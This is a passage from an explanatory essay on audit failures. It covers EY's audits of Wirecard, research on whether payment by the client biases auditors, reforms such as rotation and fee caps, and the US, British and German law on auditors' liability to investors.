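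At first, even direct contact with the banks wrongly suggested that the money existed. In early March, a branch employee at one bank told KPMG investigators that the accounts held money for Wirecard. Later that month, EY received confirmations from both banks naming Wirecard companies as the owners of the money. KPMG saw only scans and withheld judgement on them because it wanted confirmations sent directly by the departments responsible for answering such requests.

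EY then asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of the accounts in four instalments. This was a better test of whether the money existed than checking paperwork, because someone who can forge a bank letter can't necessarily produce €440 million. Wirecard gave various reasons for postponing the transfers, and the money never came. EY also interviewed Wirecard managers in Manila and business partners in Dubai. Finally, senior managers at the banks told EY that the confirmations were "spurious".

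On 15 June EY reported the findings to Wirecard's supervisory board and to BaFin, the German financial regulator. Thomas Eichelmann, the board's chairman, asked several times whether they were true. On 18 June Wirecard disclosed that EY had not found sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of balances in the 2019 accounts, according to *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the dissenting opinion on the parliamentary inquiry by the right-wing party AfD. EY refused to sign those accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

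### What investigators found in EY's files

The parliamentary committee appointed Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner to examine EY's work. His team reviewed 90 gigabytes of data, including working papers and 40,000 emails. According to The Irish Times, Wambach found serious shortcomings in the audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed indicators of fraud risk, had not fully applied professional guidelines, and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* quotes an unnamed person who said Wambach's report listed about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud.

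Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021) covers the 2018 audit, which took place after the first allegations about Singapore. Wambach concluded that Wirecard's data was not detailed enough to check the individual payments the partners had supposedly processed. EY had apparently verified the revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, and inconsistencies in those documents could have alarmed it. EY also had not fully audited the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo. So although EY had added staff and hours, it still relied on the same kinds of evidence.

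EY said at the time that it had not received the addendum and could not comment on it. The main report was classified too, but the newspaper Handelsblatt later published it in full. EY filed a criminal complaint in response, according to City AM's *EY files criminal complaint over German newspaper’s leaked report*.

Apas, Germany's audit regulator, announced in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audit clients "of public interest", such as listed companies. EY could keep its existing clients. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reported that Apas also sanctioned five individual auditors. Another seven had given up their licences, so Apas could not sanction them.

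People familiar with the Apas investigation told the Financial Times that the regulator had found the audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal in early 2024, saying it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings, according to The Irish Times. The sources said the lack of a finding of intent was a key reason for EY's decision, partly because it limits what investors and Wirecard's administrator can recover in court.

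### Testing EY's defence

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud". Much of this is true. Bellenhaus has admitted forging documents meant for EY, and the trustee passed them on. The banks' false confirmations and the reassurance KPMG got at a branch show that even contact with a bank could mislead an investigator.

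But fraudsters can deceive a careless auditor too. EY's defence would be strong if it had sought the best available evidence and received convincing forgeries. For the escrow accounts in Singapore, EY seems to have accepted weaker evidence, even after the trustee had contradicted it in writing. A direct request to OCBC might have failed because of secrecy laws or produced another forgery. Either result would have made the fraud harder to sustain than another letter from Citadelle did.

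EY's work in 2020 is probably the best evidence against its defence. Once EY asked Wirecard to transfer money as well as produce documents, and questioned senior bankers, the deception lasted only a few months. An auditor would not normally ask a client to move €440 million just to prove it has the money, and EY had far more reason for suspicion in 2020 than in 2016. Still, the trustee's denial in 2016 gave EY reason to doubt a specific balance, and it could have demanded a smaller transfer then. The accounts EY signed were wrong, and for at least the three years covered by Apas, its opinions on them also lacked proper support.

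This all looks simpler in hindsight than it was. KPMG and Wambach's firm also compete with EY, and Apas's detailed reasoning is known mainly through unnamed sources. But the findings of the regulator and the parliamentary investigator, along with the published emails, all indicate that EY relied too heavily on Wirecard and the trustee.

### Was there commercial pressure?

The evidence is much thinner than at Enron. EY earned nearly €10 million for auditing Wirecard over a decade, far less than Enron paid Andersen in 2000 alone. No published document shows EY partners discussing what Wirecard might pay them in future, and nothing suggests that Wirecard had a critic at EY removed, as Enron did at Andersen.

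EY had a commercial reason to value Wirecard as a client. The Irish Times noted that EY audited fewer DAX companies than KPMG and PwC and had long wanted more. Wirecard became a more attractive client when it joined the index in 2018, but EY had already accepted the trustee's reversal in 2016. A desire for prestigious clients could have discouraged EY from asking hard questions, but no published evidence connects that desire to any particular audit decision.

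Other organisations made similar mistakes without earning audit fees from Wirecard. The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, examined BaFin and FREP, the private panel that then reviewed German companies' accounts. FREP did not select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for review, despite the press allegations. ESMA found that FREP should have been more sceptical when it examined the 2014 accounts. ESMA also thought that both bodies should have started looking into third-party acquiring before October 2019.

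Neither body had EY's duties or its access to Wirecard's records, so the comparison does not excuse EY. But it shows that people with no audit fee to protect could still give Wirecard too much credit. EY may also have found it hard to challenge evidence it had accepted in earlier years, since doing so would have cast doubt on its own opinions. That explanation fits what happened, but there is little direct evidence for it either.

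### The criminal trial

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022, alongside Bellenhaus and the company's former head of accounting. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and put the damage at €3 billion. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges. The former head of accounting denies being an accomplice.

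Braun says he knew nothing of the fraud. He says the third-party business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member who disappeared in 2020, diverted the money. If that were true, EY would have missed a theft from a genuine business. The judges have rejected this theory as speculation, and the administrator has found no trace of the money. The court has also shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. However, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reports that no document proving Braun's involvement beyond doubt had emerged by mid-November 2026. The chat histories on his phone were missing when he handed it to prosecutors.

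On 3 December 2026 the court discussed hearing the prosecution's closing speech the following Thursday and giving its verdict on 14 January 2027. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* warned that further delays were possible. EY is not a defendant, but Munich prosecutors opened separate investigations into current and former EY partners who had led the Wirecard audits, and said in 2024 that these investigations were still under way.

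## Does being paid by the client bend an auditor's judgement?

Enron paid Andersen and Wirecard paid EY, but companies also pay the auditors who do their work well, so these two scandals don't show whether being paid by the client distorts auditors' opinions. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the conflict of interest that arises when organisations hire, pay and even fire the auditors who are supposed to check them on other people's behalf. It also gives the accounting profession's view that auditors can still be independent enough for users to rely on them. Researchers have tested that view in experiments and with data on fees.

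### Deliberate concession and gradual drift

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals more often slant their conclusions without noticing, as pressures build up gradually, than by conscious choice. They call this process "moral seduction". Economic models of auditing usually assume that auditors choose consciously between an honest audit and collusion with managers, such as signing accounts they know are wrong to keep the fee. Moore and colleagues consider this the exception.

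One example runs over four years. In the first, the auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the breach together. At each step, objecting brings a certain loss now, such as an angry client and less income, while staying quiet carries a distant chance of exposure, and people who face a sure loss tend to gamble. The auditor also only has to approve what the client proposes, and people endorse someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they make one themselves.

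Andersen's dealings with Enron fit this pattern fairly well, from the errors it waived in 1997 to the Raptors. BF Borgers does not, because unconscious bias cannot explain changing the dates on old working papers.

Whether bias is deliberate or unconscious affects which remedies could work. The threat of prison may deter an auditor who would knowingly sign false accounts, but not one who sincerely believes she is being fair. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. At SEC hearings in 2000, the accounting industry pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that unconscious bias would leave no incriminating memo. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute from the files of any one case. A better test is to give similar auditors the same problem and change only whom they work for.

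### Same accounts, different employer

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that US rules did not clearly settle, such as when a company should count revenue. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for a potential outside investor. The auditors then said whether they would accept the company's accounting and what they thought the right accounting was.

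Auditors who imagined working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time (p = 0.037). The first group's own valuations were also slightly more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment found an effect even though nobody's pay depended on the answers and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had all come from Andersen after its conviction, and several worried about its reputation, so they were probably stricter than most auditors. A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no neutral group. Someone advising an investor has a reason to be especially strict, so the result suggests that auditors favour whoever employs them, but it doesn't show how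 much of the gap is leniency towards the company.

The researchers also varied the order of the questions, so that some auditors worked out their own answer before seeing the company's. This made no significant difference. The result is weak evidence against one of the remedies in the 2006 article, having auditors make independent assessments instead of ratifying the client's.

In a second experiment, with 112 members of the public, Moore and colleagues tested whether people could suppress the bias. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers then privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million,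 but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some advisers received a flat fee, some a small base payment plus a share of the result, and some the same base payment plus whatever future business their client chose to give them. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, which suggests that loyalty matters more than how the fee is calculated. But the experiment had only 56 advisers in six groups, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay.

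### Reputation as a counterweight

The main counterargument is that an audit firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) sets out the standard economic version. A company can check its own books, so it hires an outside auditor mainly to "rent" a reputation for honesty. An auditor known to sign anything would have no reputation to rent out, and a firm with thousands of clients should never risk its reputation for one of them.

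This works better for the firm than for the partner in charge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client will bring the firm €10 million of profit over the next decade and that a scandal would cost it €1 billion. Giving in to the client pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. If about a third of frauds are exposed, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, the firm should refuse. But suppose the partner works only for this client. Losing it would cost her €2 million in future earnings, while a scandal would cost her €5 million, because her colleagues would bear most of the damage. She gains by giving in if the chance of exposure is below 40%.

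Reputation therefore protects investors only if the firm can control its partners, which Andersen failed to do at Enron. Eisenberg and Macey add that consulting work gave clients a quieter way to pressure auditors. A company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose it and may attract the SEC's attention, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone.

There is some evidence that reputation restrains auditors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* describes David Larcker's research on accruals, the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, which can be a sign of manipulation when large. Audit firms were more careful with the accounts of clients that supplied a larger share of their revenue. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) studied local offices, where one client matters much more than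 it does to the whole firm, and found that Big Five offices reported more conservatively on their larger clients. Both results are averages, so a few offices could still have given in badly to client pressure.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from outside accounting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

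Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system and moved the others to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
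- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, in unannounced visits that usually came within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

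Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Many auditors probably never took the measurements, since plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for audits that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly.

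The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). That drop depends partly on a few extreme readings, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the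 limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when readings were more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where serious penalties were likely.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The main results can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Auditors may have responded to the fact that the plant could no longer dismiss them, that an engineer might check their readings, that the fee now covered the work, or that they earned more for accuracy. To separate these effects, Duflo and colleagues would have needed a different group of plants for each combination of changes, and 473 plants were too few. The changes also support one another. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, they could keep choosing lenient ones, and auditors whom nobody checked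 could take bribes.

Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began. The bonus may have caused this, but something else could also have changed that year. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had checked their work at one of them. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so checking may help even when the client pays.

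The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a package of reforms can make auditors more truthful, but only indirect evidence that being paid by the client had made them dishonest.

Applying it to company accounts is harder still. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but Thomas Cook's goodwill can't be measured, and two careful auditors might value it differently. A bonus for agreeing with the checker could therefore teach auditors to guess what the checker will say. Financial auditors also need time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. They accept that large, well-known audit firms have more reputation to lose, but doubt that this has been enough in the United States.

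The lesson carries over best to facts that someone else can check again, such as Wirecard's supposed balance at OCBC.

### Do consulting fees make audits worse?

In 1999 non-audit services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits, according to Moore and colleagues. If fees bend judgement, the auditors who sell a client the most consulting should do the worst audits. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as later restatements, unusual accruals, or how often auditors warn that a company may not survive.

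Studies conflict on whether high consulting fees bias auditors. Moore and colleagues cite three in which the fees seemed to do so and six on the other side. One of the three, by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, had mixed results. It found no significant link between restatements and fees for internal audit work or for designing financial systems, two of the services Congress had just banned, but it did find some link for a miscellaneous group of other services.

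A correlation between how much advice a company buys from its auditor and errors in its accounts would be hard to interpret. Companies that buy a lot of advice are often merging or reorganising, which makes their accounts harder to get right whoever audits them. But an auditor who also advises a company may learn things that improve the audit, which could hide a real bias.

More recent work gives the critics some support. Using methods meant to reduce measurement error, Biswas, Griffin and Lont found in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* (2025) that higher non-audit fees led to fewer going-concern warnings around the time Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Researchers quoted by the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza business school looked at whole offices instead of single clients, and found that audit quality fell when non-audit work made up about a quarter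 of the fees an office received from its audit clients. An office busy selling consulting may give less attention to its audits, so the drop need not mean that partners were favouring clients who bought advice.

Eisenberg and Macey found no evidence that Andersen's clients restated their accounts at a different rate from clients of other large audit firms, even though Andersen sold a great deal of consulting. After Enron, many people had assumed that Andersen was worse than its rivals. The study covered about 1,000 large listed companies from 1997 to 2001 and allowed for client size, region, industry and year. Restatements became much more common over the period, but Andersen's share of them did not rise significantly.

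This supports reforming the rules for all auditors rather than blaming one firm, and it fits Dyck and colleagues' assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than others. But restatements reveal only the errors that someone found, and an average for the whole firm could hide a bad office in Houston. The comparison also cannot show whether payment by the client matters, because the clients of Andersen's rivals paid their auditors too. Studies of consulting fees can compare large fees with small ones, but they also lack a comparison group in which someone other than the client paid the auditor.

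### What governments have tried

In 2000 the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to their audit clients. The large firms lobbied hard against the ban, and 46 members of Congress questioned it with the SEC's chairman. The SEC mostly settled for requiring companies to disclose the fees. Disclosure may be a poor remedy for bias. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers gave more slanted advice when the listener knew about the conflict of interest, and other research in which people failed to discount advice they knew to be manipulative.

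After Enron, the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* banned much of this work, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and running a client's internal audit. Tax advice remained legal if the audit committee, made up of independent directors, approved it in advance. The Act also made this committee, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, formally responsible for appointing the auditor and setting the fee, though the company still pays it.

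It is hard to tell how much these limits improved audits, because the same act also created the PCAOB and made chief executives certify their accounts. Several things changed at once in Gujarat too, but here no group of listed companies stayed under the old rules for comparison. Audit committees also depend on what they are told, and Andersen did not tell Enron's committee how large the risky deals were.

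*Partner rotation* is meant to interrupt the drift that moral seduction describes. In the United States, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over the audit after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first, as one would expect if people are more careful when a successor will soon read their files. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on American audits and found little benefit from the new partner's fresh look, and no decline in quality over the old partner's term. The new partner still belongs to a firm that wants to keep the client and has already signed opinions on its earlier accounts.

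Since 2016, the European Union has also required *firm rotation*, under which listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firms after ten years. Countries may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Germany withdrew these extensions after Wirecard, but even the ten-year limit would have come too late there, because EY could still have signed a decade of accounts.

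Moore and colleagues wanted terms of about five years, during which the company could not dismiss its auditor. They acknowledged that research on compulsory firm rotation was mixed. The usual objection is that a new firm doesn't know the company, and a study of Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, found lower-quality earnings figures in the first three years after a change. The Gujarat results suggest that rotation also does little for independence if the client picks the next auditor and lenient auditors get more work. Auditors there could serve a plant for only three years in a row, yet they still filed false reports on a large scale.

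The EU's *fee cap* limits what an auditor may earn from selling permitted non-audit services to a client to 70% of the client's average audit fee over the previous three years. This is probably too loose to prevent the fall in audit quality that the Notre Dame researchers found. If every client of an office bought as much as the cap allows, non-audit work would supply about 41% of the office's fees from those clients (0.7 ÷ 1.7), and quality fell in their study at about a quarter.

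All of these rules leave the company paying its auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party directly hired the auditor in every audit market they knew of. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen has proposed an alternative in which companies would buy insurance against claims over errors in their accounts, and the insurer would choose the auditor. The insurer would have good reason to want a strict audit because it would have to pay for errors, and investors could judge from the premium how far it trusted the accounts.

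## Who can make an auditor pay for a wrong opinion?

When a company collapses after a fraud, its auditor is often the only party that can still pay large damages. The company can usually sue because it hired the auditor. Shareholders and lenders rely on the opinion most but have a much harder time suing, and their success often depends on whether the auditor was careless, reckless or dishonest.

### Why careless auditors rarely owe outsiders anything

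In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered the audit of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for the end of 1923 that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million. But Stern was insolvent, and had hidden this partly by inventing about $700,000 in debts owed by customers. The auditors gave Stern 32 signed copies, knowing it would show them to banks and other lenders. Ultramares, a finance company the auditors had never heard of, lent Stern money after seeing a copy. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for the auditors' negligence.

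Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the court, rejected the award. He argued that if carelessness were enough, a single missed forgery could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Fifteen years earlier he had let someone who had no contract with Buick sue the carmaker over a defective wheel, but far more people can rely on a balance sheet than a faulty wheel can injure.

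Cardozo treated fraud differently. Auditors who say they believe in accounts without a genuine basis may be liable to anyone they deceive, and gross negligence can be evidence that they had no such basis. He sent that part of the case back for a new trial. Many American states have since let outsiders sue for negligence if the auditor knew that a limited group would rely on the accounts for a particular kind of deal, but New York has stayed close to Cardozo's rule on negligence.

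Britain's highest court at the time, the House of Lords, reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, had reported a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million for the year to March 1984. Caparo bought shares that summer and then took over the company. It later alleged that Fidelity had in fact lost more than £400,000, and sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence and two directors, the Dickman brothers, for fraud. The Lords had to decide only whether the auditors would have owed Caparo a duty of care if its allegations were true.

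The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. Such a duty required more than the auditors being able to foresee that a takeover bidder would read the accounts. The two also needed a close enough relationship, and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. The judges reasoned that Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, rather than to help individuals decide whether to buy shares. This reasoning applied even though Caparo already owned some shares. If a careless audit harmed the company, the company could sue, and its shareholders would benefit together.

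Ultramares and Caparo protect audit firms from claims they could never pay. But the profession's own rules require auditors to judge what is material partly by what could influence lenders and future shareholders, who usually cannot sue if the audit is careless. British audit reports often add a paragraph accepting responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body, so a bank that wants more protection has to get the auditor to agree to it before lending.

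### American securities law

Congress gave investors stronger rights in 1933, two years after Ultramares. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells securities to the public. If the audited accounts in it contain a material misstatement, people who bought in the offering can sue the auditor. They don't have to prove negligence or, usually, that they read the accounts. The auditor avoids liability only by proving that it made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the accounts.

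An auditor failed this test in *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). The judge found that the accountant who checked for problems arising after the balance sheet date had been "too easily satisfied with glib answers". But section 11 caps damages at the offering price and requires buyers to show that their shares came from that offering. When a company has been listed for years, its old and new shares are mixed together on the exchange, so most buyers can't show this.

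People who bought on the exchange normally sue under *Rule 10b-5*, the SEC's general ban on fraud in securities trading. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist, and had forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The customers argued that a careful auditor would have discovered his mail rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough, because the law was aimed at intentional deception.

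The court left open whether recklessness would be enough, and federal appeals courts have since held that it is. They make recklessness hard to prove against auditors, sometimes requiring evidence that the work was so poor it amounted to no audit at all. The copied files at BF Borgers might meet that test, but an ordinary failure to ask for better evidence probably would not.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors' complaints must also state facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. Investors normally can't demand the auditor's files until a judge has decided that the complaint does this, even though those files contain much of the evidence about what the auditor knew.

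### Dividing one loss

The 1995 act also changed how much a reckless auditor pays. Under *joint and several liability*, each wrongdoer owes the full loss and can then try to recover the others' shares. *Proportionate liability* limits what each wrongdoer owes to its own share.

Suppose investors lose $100 million. A jury finds the managers 80% responsible and the auditor 20%, but the company is bankrupt and the managers can pay only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the auditor pays the other $98 million. It can claim the rest of the managers' share from them, but they can't pay it. Under purely proportionate liability, the auditor pays $20 million.

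In Rule 10b-5 cases, the act lets an auditor who did not knowingly break the law pay only its proportionate share of the damages. If some defendants can't pay, each of the others must pay an extra amount, up to half of its own share, which here means up to another $10 million. An auditor who knowingly broke the law is still liable for all the damages.

| Rule | Auditor pays | Investors recover |
|---|---|---|
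| Joint and several | $98 million | $100 million |
| Purely proportionate | $20 million | $22 million |
| 1995 act, reckless auditor | $30 million | $32 million |
| 1995 act, auditor who knew | $98 million | $100 million |

These figures leave out an exception for plaintiffs with a net worth of $200,000 or less who lost more than a tenth of it. They can still collect the unpaid shares in full from the other defendants.

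Proportionate liability is meant to keep the auditor from paying the managers' 80% just because it has money, but somebody has to bear that loss if the managers are insolvent, and the investors were not at fault. Congress did not extend proportionate liability to auditors under section 11, so even a merely careless auditor can still owe the whole loss on a share offering.

### Germany's cap

Section 323 of the German Commercial Code makes a negligent auditor liable to the company it audits and to affiliated companies, but not to shareholders or lenders. It also caps liability, which for Wirecard's audits was limited to €4 million per audit unless the auditor had acted intentionally. The cap applied even to gross negligence, a breach of duty so serious that the auditor ignored what should have been obvious.

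EY gave clean opinions on five years of accounts, from 2014 to 2018, so five capped claims would come to €20 million, while the missing cash alone was €1.9 billion. The claims would come to somewhat more if a court counted the audits of the parent company's own accounts and the group accounts separately.

After Wirecard, parliament raised the limits for financial years beginning after 31 December 2021:

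| Company audited | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Has securities on a regulated market | €16 million | No cap |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other companies | €1.5 million | €12 million |

Liability for intentional breaches has no cap in any category. The reform does not apply to the Wirecard audits, and it did not give shareholders a claim for negligence.

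Shareholders have to use general tort law, mainly the rule against intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals. In German law, intent includes *conditional intent*, which means recognising that harm is possible and accepting it. An auditor who suspects that money may be missing is negligent if they sign trusting that it will turn up, but acts with conditional intent if they sign regardless of whether it exists. The two audits could look identical from outside, so a court has to infer the auditor's state of mind from emails, working papers and how obvious the warnings were.

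The degree of fault therefore matters far more than the size of the loss. If EY was only negligent, even grossly, it owes Wirecard's estate a capped sum and the shareholders nothing under section 323. If it acted with intent, it may owe both of them damages without any cap. Other countries put the dividing line elsewhere:

| Legal route | Who can sue | Fault needed | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
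| English negligence law | The company | Negligence | No statutory cap |
| US section 11 | Buyers in an offering | Auditor must prove it was careful | Loss up to the offering price |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Investors who traded | Intent or recklessness | Mainly the auditor's own share, unless it knew |
| German section 323, before the reform | The company | Negligence | €4 million per listed-company audit, unless intentional |
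| German tort law | Shareholders and lenders | Intent, including conditional intent | No cap |

The audit regulator did not establish criminal intent at EY. That does not bind the civil courts, which can examine conditional intent themselves, but it means the claimants must produce the evidence.

### The Wirecard suits

The first investor suits against EY failed quickly in Munich's regional court. In December 2021 the appeals court objected that the judges had made things too easy for themselves, according to Schirp & Partner's *Breaking news at Wirecard and EY* (2021), a statement by a law firm acting for investors. In March 2022 the regional court referred the questions common to many suits to the Bavarian Supreme Court for *model proceedings*, a German procedure in which one court settles shared questions while the individual suits wait. Almost 8,700 investors had sued at one stage, and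 another 19,000 had registered claims, stol.it reported.

One of the referred questions, on conditional intent, was whether EY had accepted that its opinions might be wrong by signing them without seeing original bank statements and confirmations for the escrow accounts, or without checking the payments into them. The Bavarian court (BayObLG) did not answer it and instead ruled, in its *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), that claims against the auditor did not belong in the model proceedings.

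The version of the law on model proceedings that applied until July 2024 covered claims over false information to the capital market. The court reasoned that EY had not given the market any information, because Wirecard had published the opinions in its annual reports and EY had not taken on the task of informing investors by agreeing to do the audits. The court also ruled out model proceedings for claims that EY had helped Wirecard mislead the market. Like Caparo, the ruling rests on a narrow view of whom the auditor is addressing. But it concerned only procedure and did not decide whether EY was liable.

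Shareholders then lost most of their hope of recovering money from Wirecard itself. About 50,000 of them had registered claims of roughly €8.5 billion in its insolvency, against assets of about €650 million, according to Fiedler's *BGH* (2025). On 13 November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that these were not ordinary insolvency claims. Other creditors therefore come first, and shareholders will almost certainly get nothing, according to FGS's *Wirecard Ruling* (2025). That left EY as the only defendant with enough money to cover a meaningful share of their losses.

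Four weeks later the same court decided a separate dispute between EY and Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, who wanted to see EY's audit files. Some auditors had argued that their independence meant they owed a client no such access. The court disagreed. An audit is partly a service to the company, it held, so the auditor has to account for its work as other agents do. SZA's *Federal Court of Justice rules on auditors' duty to inform*, by a law firm that has acted for the administrator, sets out the details:

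- EY must report what is in the files, allow the administrator to inspect them and hand over documents.
- It may hold back some material, such as working papers made only for internal purposes and notes of personal impressions, but courts must read these exceptions narrowly.
- If EY wants to withhold a document, it has to show why that particular document falls under an exception.

EY won an important point on time limits. The right to information and inspection expires three years after the end of the year in which the auditor finished the audit, even if the company had no reason to ask. EY signed its opinion on Wirecard's 2015 accounts in April 2016, so the right would ordinarily have expired at the end of 2019, six months before Wirecard collapsed. The trustee first denied holding the money during that 2015 audit. SZA advises companies to consider inspecting their auditors' files regularly,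 even without signs of trouble. This is sensible for honest managers, but the managers of a fraudulent company won't want to collect evidence of the fraud.

Jaffé's own damages claim in Stuttgart, for about €1.5 billion, still appears to be undecided. That is roughly 75 times what five capped claims would yield, so he can recover nearly all of it only by proving intent, and the files are the most likely place to find proof. EY can also argue that Wirecard's managers caused much of the loss.

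On 26 February 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a bank that had lent to Wirecard could pursue EY without waiting for the model proceedings (Glade Michel Wirtz, *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG*, 2026). In October the court announced that it had rejected the investors' appeals against the Bavarian ruling. The appellants were the model claimant (a bank employee from Hesse who had lost half a million euros) and 1,076 others, and another 566 people had joined them (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Investors can still sue EY for breaching its audit duties, but only in individual suits.

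*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reported that some of their lawyers welcomed this because suits that had been on hold could start again. But different judges may now assess the same audits differently, and investors who only registered a claim will have to file a suit. Courts will also have to decide whether each investor must prove that the false accounts led them to buy, or can, without such proof, recover the amount by which the fraud had inflated the share price. The model proceedings were supposed to settle that question too.

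### NMC Health in London

A case in London went much further than any of the German suits. NMC Health, a hospital company based in Abu Dhabi, was worth £8.6 billion at its peak on the London Stock Exchange. The short seller Muddy Waters questioned its accounts in December 2019, and NMC went into administration in April 2020. Britain's financial regulator later found that NMC had kept two sets of records and understated its debt by $4 billion.

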